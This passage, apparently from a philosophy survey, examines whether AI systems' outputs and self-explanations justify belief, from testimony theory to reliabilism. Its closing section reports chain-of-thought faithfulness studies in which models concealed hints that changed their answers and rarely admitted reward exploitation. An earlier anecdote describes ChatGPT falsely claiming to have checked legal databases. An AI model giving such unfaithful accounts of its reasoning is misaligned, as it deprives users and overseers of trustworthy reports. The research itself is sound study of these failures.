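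Bell (2026), in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes the related objection that a list of the features of AI-testimony does not explain how those features bear on whether to believe it. Bell adds that the second condition excludes cases that ought to interest philosophers. Suppose a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one as her own. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems testify and argues that Freiman's intermediate category is unnecessary.

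### Whether the reader takes the output at face value

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by what the reader does with the output. A reader who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier trying to tell the truth, while a reader who uses it to reach some other belief regards the source as an instrument that reacts to the world. Readers can take either attitude towards a person or a machine.

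To show that people can treat human speech this way, Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and therefore calls a clear sky yellow. A researcher who has studied him for some time hears him say this and correctly concludes that the sky is blue. Iizuka also cites the story that the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares after a shoeshine boy recommended buying, because he took the boy's enthusiasm as a sign that prices would soon fall. Similarly, when ChatGPT translates the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as a word for losing a contest, a user who has noticed this pattern can substitute the right word.

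Each attitude has its own conditions for justified belief. A reader who regards the system as an instrument needs it to be stable, needs proper grounds for thinking so, and must have a reliable way of getting from its output to her belief. For a reader who takes the output at face value, two things matter: how often the system is right, and how well she can filter out its mistakes. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and let *b* be the probability that the reader judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then

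*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the system is right 60% of the time and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes will be true. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a reader with good judgment. But if she judges no better than a coin toss, *b* is 0.5, the formula reduces to *a*, and only 60% of the statements she believes will be true.

A reader of the heart-disease explanation may be able to filter some of its claims and not others. A cardiologist can probably judge whether an abnormal tracing supports the diagnosis, but she has much less evidence about whether the tracing led the model to its answer, since nothing in the patient's record bears on this. Her *b* for the process claim may be close to 0.5, in which case her belief will be about as reliable as the model's statements about itself. Iizuka warns that even a good filter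 for human speakers may fail with machines, because it is unknown whether machines give the same signs of error and because people tend to respond to them as if they were human.

Treating the model as an instrument might not solve the problem. Suppose tests showed that the sentence "her age played no part" appears in the model's explanations only when age did affect the answer. A reader who knew this could take the sentence as evidence that age mattered. But if the model produced the sentence for every patient, the sentence would carry no information about whether age affected the answer.

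Iizuka thinks chatbots suit this approach better than people do. It can be disrespectful to treat a person's words as mere symptoms, and rude to keep asking them slight variations of a question to see how they react. These concerns don't apply to current chatbots, and millions of users can share the quirks they discover. But if a developer changes the model, users will have to learn its quirks again.

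The classification also does not separate what a reader believes from why she believes it. A hospital official who has checked the model against a thousand confirmed diagnoses may believe its next diagnosis exactly as written. Iizuka would say that the official regards the model as a testifier, although she believes it because it has been accurate when checked, which is also why an engineer believes a pressure gauge.

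### Partial assertion and make-believe

Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots are "proto-asserters", meaning that they have only some of the features of a speaker who asserts things, or have them to a limited degree. This view is meant to explain why chatbots seem to assert things while still taking account of the objections. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and chatbots can defend a statement, explain it and retract it when someone shows that it is unsupported. People complain when a chatbot invents a fact, but not when it invents a character in a story they asked for, which suggests that they treat only some of its outputs as statements of fact.

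Williams and Bayne compare a chatbot's statements with the answer of a toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not fully understand the word or grasp what her listener knows, and it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They argue that the usual objections to treating chatbots as making assertions show that chatbots, like the toddler, have the required abilities only in part. A blind person can partly understand the word "red" from its connections with other words, and a language model might do the same. As evidence of something like belief, they cite a 2024 study in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering these patterns made the models process false statements as true and true ones as false. The evidence that models can reason about what other people think is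 weaker, and Williams and Bayne call this ability "at best brittle".

Some philosophers think that assertion, like promising, does not come in degrees. Another worry is that Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints might count as a proto-asserter, because it responds to correction. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer cannot explain or defend its readings and lacks most of the other features of assertion. Even if assertion comes in degrees, it is unclear how much reason a partial assertion gives someone to believe it. A toddler's parents, for example, believe what she says about a trip to the zoo because they know her, and perhaps because they know that her grandmother had planned one.

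Some features of a proto-asserter are still useful to a reader. She can ask the diagnostic model why the tracing is abnormal and take its reply to a cardiologist, which helps her assess the support claim. If she challenges the process claim, the model will generate another statement about its workings, which she will have the same difficulty judging.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. Mainstream theories explain meaning by a speaker's intentions, social conventions or the right causal connections between words and things, and Mallory thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions. To explain how people nevertheless learn from chatbots, Mallory argues that users engage in a form of make-believe, treating the output as the speech of a fictional character.

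Make-believe of this kind can convey facts. A teacher might tell her pupils to imagine Italy as a boot to help them find the town of Crotone on its arch. A person using a pocket calculator treats it as answering her question, although on Mallory's view it produces only marks. She learns the sum because the marks reliably match the results of arithmetic. A Ouija board allows a similar game, but its messages do not reliably match anything.

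The main rival explanation is that users are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew this conclusion when his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. If she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

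Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, such as people who argue with a bot online without realising what it is. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as just a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it seems much closer to a real speaker. One could also doubt that a worried patient reading her heart diagnosis is pretending anything. Mallory could reply that the patient pretends only that someone is telling her the diagnosis, and that her belief about her heart is real.

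Under fictionalism, a process claim can be true of the character and false of the software. Mallory distinguishes the two, noting that Siri has remained the same character while Apple has changed the software underneath. In the make-believe, a doctor-like character reports that chest pain and the tracing persuaded it. That could be true of the character even if the software reached its answer another way, just as Sherlock Holmes may solve a case by noticing mud on a boot although Conan Doyle chose the murderer in advance. The hospital official deciding whether to use the system needs to know about the software.

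### Treating AI systems as testifiers for some purposes

Bell would keep the human concept of testimony unchanged and use it as a model. Bell thinks a philosopher with a question about AI should start by treating the system as if it were a human testifier, unless it obviously differs from one in a way that matters to the question. Bell takes the conditions for doing this from Mary Hesse's theory of analogy in science. The human and AI cases must have observable similarities, those similarities must help produce or explain the property of interest in the human case, and there must be no known difference that would prevent them from doing so in the AI case.

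Suppose a patient has to choose between two diagnostic systems that disagree. When human experts disagree, a layperson can consider their track records, their possible biases and what other experts think, because these bear on which expert is more likely to be right. Bell thinks they apply to AI systems for the same reason. However, if five chatbots agree because their developers trained them on much the same text, their agreement may be weaker evidence than that of five doctors who examined the patient separately.

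Bell's main illustration comes from Amber Ross, who asks when people may defer to an AI system whose workings they cannot understand. Ross starts from conditions for deferring to a human expert. The layperson must not have done the reasoning herself and must be unable to do it or to assess the evidence. Ross's version for AI requires that neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the required scale, that transparent systems cannot do it in practice, and that nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Bell points out that a cruder version, requiring only that nobody had yet done the task, would allow people to defer to a machine on something they could easily check.

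Bell largely concedes the objection that this method helps only with easy questions, and says it is less suited to questions that depend on how a system works inside, such as what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief. This limits its use for AI explanations. A patient can treat the answer claim much as she would a specialist's verdict and ask about the system's record. But people usually accept a specialist's account of her own reasoning because they assume she has some access to it. Treating the model as a testifier would extend this assumption to the model without showing that it is true.

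### What the label changes

Whether an explanation is classified as testimony or as an instrument reading can affect whether someone may believe it. Suppose a patient has the model's explanation but no evidence that it is accurate. A non-reductionist might allow her to believe it by default if it is testimony. If it is an instrument reading, she does not meet Sosa's conditions for believing it, because she has no ground for assuming that the instrument is reliable.

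The label matters much less once she has evidence. If she learns that the model was right about 95 of 100 similar patients, she has a good reason to believe the diagnosis, whether she calls the model's statement AI-testimony, a proto-assertion or a move in a game of make-believe. Whichever label she chooses, that record doesn't support the claim about her age.

If the diagnosis was wrong and the patient took medicine she did not need, her lawyer will want to know whether anyone vouched for the diagnosis. If the hospital was speaking through the model, she can hold the hospital responsible for what the model told her. Williams and Bayne see a problem with this idea, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script passes on someone else's assertion, but the hospital wrote no script. A proxy who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her employer believes,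 which requires abilities that chatbots may lack. Freiman spreads responsibility among the many people and organisations that helped produce the output, but leaves open how to divide it. These answers affect whom the patient can sue or resent, but not how good her evidence was when she took the medicine.

### Statements about inner states

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) argues that people change how they classify a chatbot's statements when it suits them. When a chatbot makes a statement about history or law, people dispute it, accept the chatbot's corrections and cite what it says. They are treating the chatbot as what Miranda Fricker, following Edward Craig, calls an informant, as opposed to a mere source of information such as a thermometer. But if the chatbot says "I find this problem interesting", they tend to reply that it is only saying that. Petruzella claims that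 people dismiss such statements because of what the speaker is, without considering the evidence, but does not claim that AI systems have feelings.

People dismiss only some of the statements AI systems make about themselves. Petruzella distinguishes reports about how a system is functioning, such as "I'm uncertain about this", from statements of preference, statements that suggest pleasure or interest, and claims of conscious experience. Researchers take reports of uncertainty seriously and try to improve them. People mostly reject the last two kinds, and Petruzella finds it suspicious that these are the ones that might create moral obligations.

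People often reject an AI system's statements about its own feelings because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Petruzella replies that it learned about the Battle of Hastings in the same way. People also tend to accept a system's denial that it has feelings but attribute any claim that it has them to training, although training could have produced either. Sincere denials can also be wrong. Some patients with depersonalisation disorder report that they are like automatons with no inner life, although they clearly continue to have experiences.

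The best defence of the double standard is that historians examined evidence about Hastings before they wrote the texts from which the system learned. Those texts also describe human feelings, but nobody wrote them by examining this system's feelings. Petruzella answers that people believe one another's reports of pain without such evidence. A defender can reply that humans have reason to think other humans are conscious because they are biologically similar. Petruzella accepts that this has some force but asks which similarities matter and whether a machine could ever have them.

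Petruzella grants that factual statements are easier to check and that this may justify treating them somewhat differently. It probably justifies a larger difference than Petruzella allows. A reader can reasonably believe a statement about Hastings without checking it, because people have checked many similar statements from the same system. Statements about feelings have no comparable record. Someone who consistently treats AI systems as instruments can also answer the charge of inconsistency, since people trust any instrument only for what they have calibrated it to measure.

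But the lack of a record is a reason to suspend judgment, and it applies equally to a system's denials. Any evidence that might become available should still be considered. Petruzella suggests comparing systems' reports about themselves with their behaviour and with what researchers find inside them, and deciding in advance which findings would count. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) proposes a basic consistency test. If a system answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", its answers are poor evidence of whether it can.

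Process claims resemble statements about feelings in some ways and statements about history in others. The medical texts a model learned from contain many doctors' accounts of how they reached a diagnosis, but these accounts are not evidence of how the model reached its own. Unlike a claim to feel interest, though, the sentence "her age played no part" makes a prediction that outsiders can test by changing the age in the record.

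## When an explanation gives a reader reason to believe

The patient can ask whether the model's explanation should make her more confident that she has heart disease without settling whether the model has testified. She already had the diagnosis. The explanation adds that her chest pain and the abnormal tracing point to heart disease, and that her age played no part. How much this should raise her confidence depends partly on how reliable the model is and partly on what she can check.

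### More say-so or a checkable argument

If a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number, a user who cannot factor it has to rely on the program. If the program adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can multiply the two numbers herself, which gives her a reason to believe the answer even if the program is usually wrong. But if the program adds only that the number failed a standard test, she has a second statement that is only as reliable as the program.

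Most explanations are part argument and part say-so. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes esoteric statements, which fall within the expert's field and which a layperson cannot judge from her own knowledge, from exoteric statements, which fall outside it and which she may be able to judge. The patient knows that she has chest pain, but she cannot tell whether the tracing is abnormal or how strongly the two findings together suggest heart disease. For her, most of the explanation is therefore further say-so. A cardiologist who has the tracing can check the same sentences as an argument, but the claim about the model's process is still say-so for her unless somebody tests the model.

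Goldman calls the cardiologist's justification direct, because she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. A listener who cannot follow the argument may still get indirect justification, by inferring from the way the speaker argues that the speaker probably knows the subject. Suppose two experts debate, and one answers all of her rival's evidence while the rival never answers hers. Goldman thinks a listener could reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one.

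### The novice's problem

Goldman's main question is how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The question is old: in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. A novice cannot use her own opinions about medicine to decide, because she has none that she trusts.

The people who most need an explanation are usually the least able to check it, which limits what explanations can do. A Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, gives the example of a physician who explains to a patient how she chose a cancer treatment, including the doses and their timing. If the explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence for the treatment, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise it as evidence. A simpler explanation would be easier to follow but would leave out much of what would convince another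 doctor. The dissertation treats the user of an AI system as in a similar position.

The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that they are good. Besides the experts' arguments, she can consider whether other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. He may be justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman points out that evidence about a speaker can affect justification in this way whether or not hearers have a default right to believe, so his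 point does not depend on who is right in the dispute between reductionists and their opponents.

*No Trespassing!*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead novices to a better justified judgment. This objection concerns experts who disagree. A patient using a single diagnostic system may be better off if somebody has tested it on patients like her and she can find out the result.

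### Why the usual signs of a good source fail with chatbots

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that most of the methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online fail with chatbots. One method is to judge the writing's style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the subject while learning to talk about it. Style is not a reliable sign of knowledge in language models, which can be fluent when they are wrong. Goldman had already warned that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge even in people, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

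A reader can also reject some errors by checking whether the content is plausible. In 2023, ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader who knows no philosophy can see that the names don't match. But Magnus thinks plausibility gives little reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot does not distinguish its guesses from its assertions. Some models now give confidence estimates, but a reader would still need evidence that these estimates match how often the models are right.

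Calibration means checking a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This works fairly well with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus found that ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but often gave terrible ones when he then asked about the related but obscure James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, so the good answers about inductive risk had apparently made the bad ones more likely.

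Consulting several sources is safer unless they merely repeat one another, like the followers of a guru in one of Goldman's examples. Asking the same chatbot twice may be little better. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access. The lawyer treated this false process claim as independent confirmation.

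Magnus also argues, less convincingly, that a chatbot could never be an authority because it models only what people write and has no concern for truth. A clock has no concern for the time either, but people rely on it because it is accurate. Magnus's examples also predate chatbots that can search a database and open the cases they cite. However, a more accurate chatbot could still be hard to judge by its style or by calibration.

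Magnus concludes that people should not trust chatbots unless they can clearly explain why. A good test record would be one such explanation, but chatbots change between versions and respond differently to small changes of wording, and for many recommendations there is no agreed right answer to test against. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing the individual recommendation instead. Their procedure asks a model to choose between two options, and then:

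1. repeats the question;
2. rewords it or reorders the options without changing the decision;
3. makes the circumstances more specific;
4. moves to broader or related circumstances.

A recommendation that changes at either of the first two steps gets the lowest of four ratings, and one that stays the same through every step gets the highest. For all seven models tested, higher ratings were associated with more agreement among people who considered the same choices independently, and six of these associations were statistically significant. The ratings also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not. A reader could use such a test without any explanation from the model. But a high rating doesn't guarantee that a recommendation is right, since a model can be consistently wrong and people can agree on a mistake.

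### How much a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and when a diagnosis is right, the patient finds the explanation convincing in 95% of cases. How much reason a convincing explanation gives her to believe a diagnosis also depends on how often she would find the explanation convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

Suppose she finds 90% of the explanations for wrong diagnoses convincing. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. She will find the explanations convincing for 760 of the right diagnoses and 180 of the wrong ones, so 760 of the 940 convincing explanations accompany a right diagnosis. That is about 81%, barely more than the 80% she started with. If she finds only 30% of the explanations for wrong diagnoses convincing, that 180 falls to 60. Then 760 of the 820 convincing explanations, or about 93%, accompany a right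 diagnosis.

Iizuka's formula for a reader who filters out a source's mistakes assumes that she is equally good at recognising true and false statements. Without that assumption, let *p* be the probability that the answer is right before anyone reads the explanation, *c* the probability of a convincing explanation if the answer is right, and *d* the probability of one if it is wrong. The probability that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation, is

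*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *c* and *d* are equal, this reduces to *p*, so even a convincing explanation adds no support for the diagnosis. A developer could make explanations less useful by making them more persuasive. If a change in training raised *c* from 95% to 99% and *d* from 30% to 90%, a convincing explanation would support only about 81% confidence in the diagnosis instead of 93%.

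An unconvincing explanation can also be informative. If *d* is 30%, it should lower the patient's confidence from 80% to about 22%, which is a strong reason to get another opinion. If *d* is 90%, it should lower the patient's confidence only to about 67%.

These rates depend on the reader as well as the model. A patient might find 90% of the explanations for wrong diagnoses convincing, while a cardiologist who reads the same explanations alongside the tracing might find only 30% convincing. The patient's problem is then that her *d* is close to her *c*. Experiments are needed to measure how well real readers separate good explanations from bad ones.

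The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes a similar point about explanation software. The software's output can help directly, by giving the probability that the prediction is correct, or indirectly, by letting a person learn more about the case than she otherwise would. A list of the features that most influenced a heart diagnosis can help only indirectly, and it may not help the patient at all if she does not know what those features mean for her heart.

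The calculation applies separately to each claim. For the claim that her age played no part, *c* is the probability that the model produces it when age had no influence, and *d* is the probability that the model produces it when age did have an influence.

### Whether reliability is enough

Few readers know any of these probabilities. Reliabilists would say that a reader can be justified without knowing them, and some philosophers conclude that she does not need an explanation either. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with Richard Feldman's example of two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. One is a novice who is guessing, and the other is an expert who recognises the bird but could not say exactly how. According to reliabilism, only the expert is justified, and an image classifier that identifies birds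 reliably can justify belief in the same way.

The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs. The evidence for its reliability comes mostly from outside the algorithm, and Durán sorts it into three kinds. One is technical performance, such as low error rates and a history of successful use. Another is how well the algorithm fits established scientific knowledge, including the judgment of experts who helped build it. The third is whether it has survived debate, testing and replication in the relevant communities. No single indicator is decisive, and how much each one counts depends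 on the case.

Durán does not think accuracy is enough to justify belief. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and by their measure it was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category and no accepted body of knowledge connects it with facial features.

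He adds that this would be so however accurate the program was, which is hard to reconcile with defining reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs. His better argument may be in a footnote, where he doubts that the program would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. On that argument, the lack of any scientific connection matters because it is a sign that the test result will not carry over to other people. Durán gives a medical example of this kind of failure. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly did well in the United States, but at hospitals in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Smart and colleagues give another example, dragonflies, which find water by its polarised light and so also land in pools of oil, where they get stuck.

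Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism attributes reliability to the wrong thing, because a belief depends on both what the machine does and how the person interprets it. They imagine a police officer steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory when the screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced user might conclude that there is certainly a door, whereas someone who knows the system's limitations would be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also point out that the theory does not specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable, which they think should depend on what is at stake. Since most users cannot assess a system themselves, they would have to rely on independent certification,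 which is an organised form of vouching.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a further problem for doctors who disagree with an AI system. Reliabilism seems to recommend deferring to whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on how broadly the task is described, a familiar difficulty for the theory. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) instead treats the person and the system as a team. It counts their complementarity, roughly their ability to do better together than either does alone, as one sign that the team's output is reliable.

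These criticisms refine the theory more than they refute it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept that people can add indicators and rank them. They also expect physicians to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the data behind it. But to do this, a physician needs something to assess besides the diagnosis and its error rate, and an explanation might provide it.

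In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) suggest a way explanations could help that is compatible with reliabilism. They understand trust as relying on something without monitoring it much. They argue that explanations do not increase a physician's justified trust, in this sense, in an AI system. But patients rely on the physician and the system together. If explanations help the physician notice the system's errors, the pair becomes more reliable, and patients have more reason to trust it. This seems paradoxical, because patients can trust the system only if the physicians using it do not trust it completely.

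In medicine, people have to make decisions as well as form beliefs. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares the view that doctors may use any system that has passed the usual tests of safety and reliability with the view that they also need an explanation of its output. The first view is supported by the fact that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work. Against it, Holm considers a system that recommends a double mastectomy for a cancer patient. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate but cannot tell her why this would be better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that the doctor may have good reason to think the system is right, but argues that a decision doctor and patient are supposed to make together requires more than that.

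This patient mainly lacks a support claim. She needs to know the reasons for the operation in her case, and her doctor might be able to explain them from medical research without knowing how the system reached its recommendation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, comes to a similar conclusion. He separates the question of whether a belief is justified from the question of whether people may use an opaque system when the stakes are high, and argues that the second depends on whether humans can explain the final decision. They can sometimes do this even when nobody can explain the system.

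A reader may be justified in believing an answer because the system has done well on similar cases, even without an explanation. A computational reliabilist who also wanted to believe the system's claim about how it reached the answer would have to look for separate indicators that its accounts of its own workings are reliable.

### Reasons and rationalizations

For some systems, researchers use separate software to produce the process claim. Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) describes how LIME, a widely used program, does this. LIME takes the case to be explained, such as a refused loan application, and makes many copies with a different salary, debt or credit score. It runs the original model on each copy, then fits a much simpler model to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original case. The simpler model gives each feature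 a fixed weight, and the features with the largest weights become the explanation. LIME once showed that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

Critics argue that such software gives rationalizations, much like those of a person who makes up respectable reasons for a choice after making it. Fleisher reconstructs their argument as follows:

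1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not match the original's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide much understanding.
4. Therefore these explanations do not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and denies the third, because scientists gain understanding from models with the same defects. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. It still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related, partly because it leaves out complications that make little difference. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share blood. Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in a similar way and can reveal which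 features made a difference to an output.

This is a good reply to the claim that a simplified explanation cannot be a real one, but it does not show that any particular explanation is accurate enough. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails because they have compared it with measurements. LIME's users can likewise compare the simple model with the original on nearby cases, but they must do so before relying on it. They must also avoid reading too much into the result. Holm describes an "interpretability gap" in heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced a model. A map may show that a region of the lung mattered without showing which feature of the region mattered, and a doctor is likely to assume that it was whatever she would have noticed herself.

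Even an accurate explanation of this kind may not give the system's reasons. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) attributes the opposite view to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues, and argues that it fails on both of the main accounts of acting for a reason. On one account, reasons are causes or dispositions that involve regarding something as counting in favour of the decision, and it is unclear how such a model's internal states could amount to that. On the other, giving someone's reasons means showing what made the decision look good from her point of view, which assumes that she has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks these models do not meet that condition, and that people should treat the software's output as a causal explanation. Talk of reasons might lead users to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

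Graff and Fleisher can both be right, because Fleisher's defence is about causes. If LIME correctly shows that a patient's age changed the diagnosis, the hospital official has learned what she needed to know, whether or not age was the model's "reason". The distinction between causes and reasons matters more for ordinary readers. If a colleague gives her reasons for a diagnosis, we can usually expect her to apply them to the next patient and to reconsider if they turn out to be bad, but a list of causes does not support these expectations.

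Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, applies the rationalization objection to chatbots. He argues that a chatbot's account of its own output is not really an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Fleisher's reply helps less here. LIME builds its explanation from the original model's behaviour on altered cases, which gives some assurance that the explanation is connected to the model. A chatbot does not necessarily do anything similar when it explains its own answer, so the accuracy of its explanation has to be shown in some other way.

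### Public justification in science

Scientists constantly rely on results they have not checked. They can do this partly because they can ask the people who produced the results to defend them. Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque AI systems disrupt this arrangement. *Living with Uncertainty*, by Peters, quotes her view that a researcher who classifies data must be able to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. A researcher who used an opaque system cannot do this, so she cannot take informed responsibility for choices that may depend on values. Koskinen thinks explanation software does not solve the problem, because it does not give other researchers everything they need to evaluate the result.

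Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and report that her previous diagnoses were highly accurate. Other scientists would accept this as a strong justification, even though she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her. Explanation software can highlight the features an AI system used, and may also give details of the system's training and accuracy. Peters argues that if Koskinen requires a full account of what determined a conclusion, nobody can trust human scientists either.

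This is a convincing argument against requiring complete transparency, but it does not show that the two cases are equivalent. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. One difference is that a neuroradiologist who has publicly given her criteria can hold herself to them, while a highlighted scan does not constrain what the system does next. She also offers different kinds of reasons. Her appeal to the plaques is an argument that another specialist can check, and her training and record are evidence that she is a good source.

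Peters describes ways to test a system's explanations, so scientists don't have to accept them on trust. Developers can hide the highlighted features and see whether performance drops, change one feature and see whether the output changes, or add noise to the data and see whether the explanation stays the same. They can also compare several explanation methods, although agreement between methods that work in similar ways is weaker evidence than it looks. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof and that current ones may still need much improvement. He also thinks trust comes in degrees, so research using opaque systems might deserve some trust, but less than research by humans alone.

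This answers Koskinen more fully when the task is small. If a system flags plaques on one scan, a specialist can look at the scan and decide whether they support the diagnosis, so it matters little how the system found them. If it sorts a million scans, nobody will look at most of them. Other scientists then have to rely on the system's error rate and on claims about which features it used, and those claims can justify a published result only if someone has carried out the tests that Peters describes.

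## Behavioural tests of whether models' explanations are true of them

The claim that the patient's age played no part is easy to test, but most claims about process are harder, because an explanation usually names a few things that mattered and leaves out everything else. Researchers have tried two main kinds of test. One adds something to the question that the explanation should mention if it affected the answer. The other checks whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case.

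### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the first method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or a suggestion that an expert favoured a certain answer. These features influenced the models' answers but were not mentioned in their step-by-step reasoning.

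Later versions mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step lets researchers test an explanation without knowing how the model works. If a model answers C, and then answers B after reading that a Stanford professor favours B, the professor's opinion very probably made a difference, so a full account of how the model reached its answer would include that opinion.

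The best-known results come from a study that Anthropic published in April 2025. It gave models questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and a statement that the answer had been obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

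These figures are low, but they may be better than those for earlier models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, mentioned cues significantly more often than other models.

### Results for newer models

Both models in Anthropic's study have been superseded. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

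These figures depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his criteria for an acknowledgment were broader. Within his study, grading the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. So figures such as 25% or 70% don't measure how honest a model is in general.

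How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Of the hints that changed their answers, models acknowledged 79.4% of those about unauthorised access, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the claims about their own earlier answers. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may be more likely to mention a hint that looks improper. If so, their explanations are least complete about ordinary influences, such as a user's opinion.

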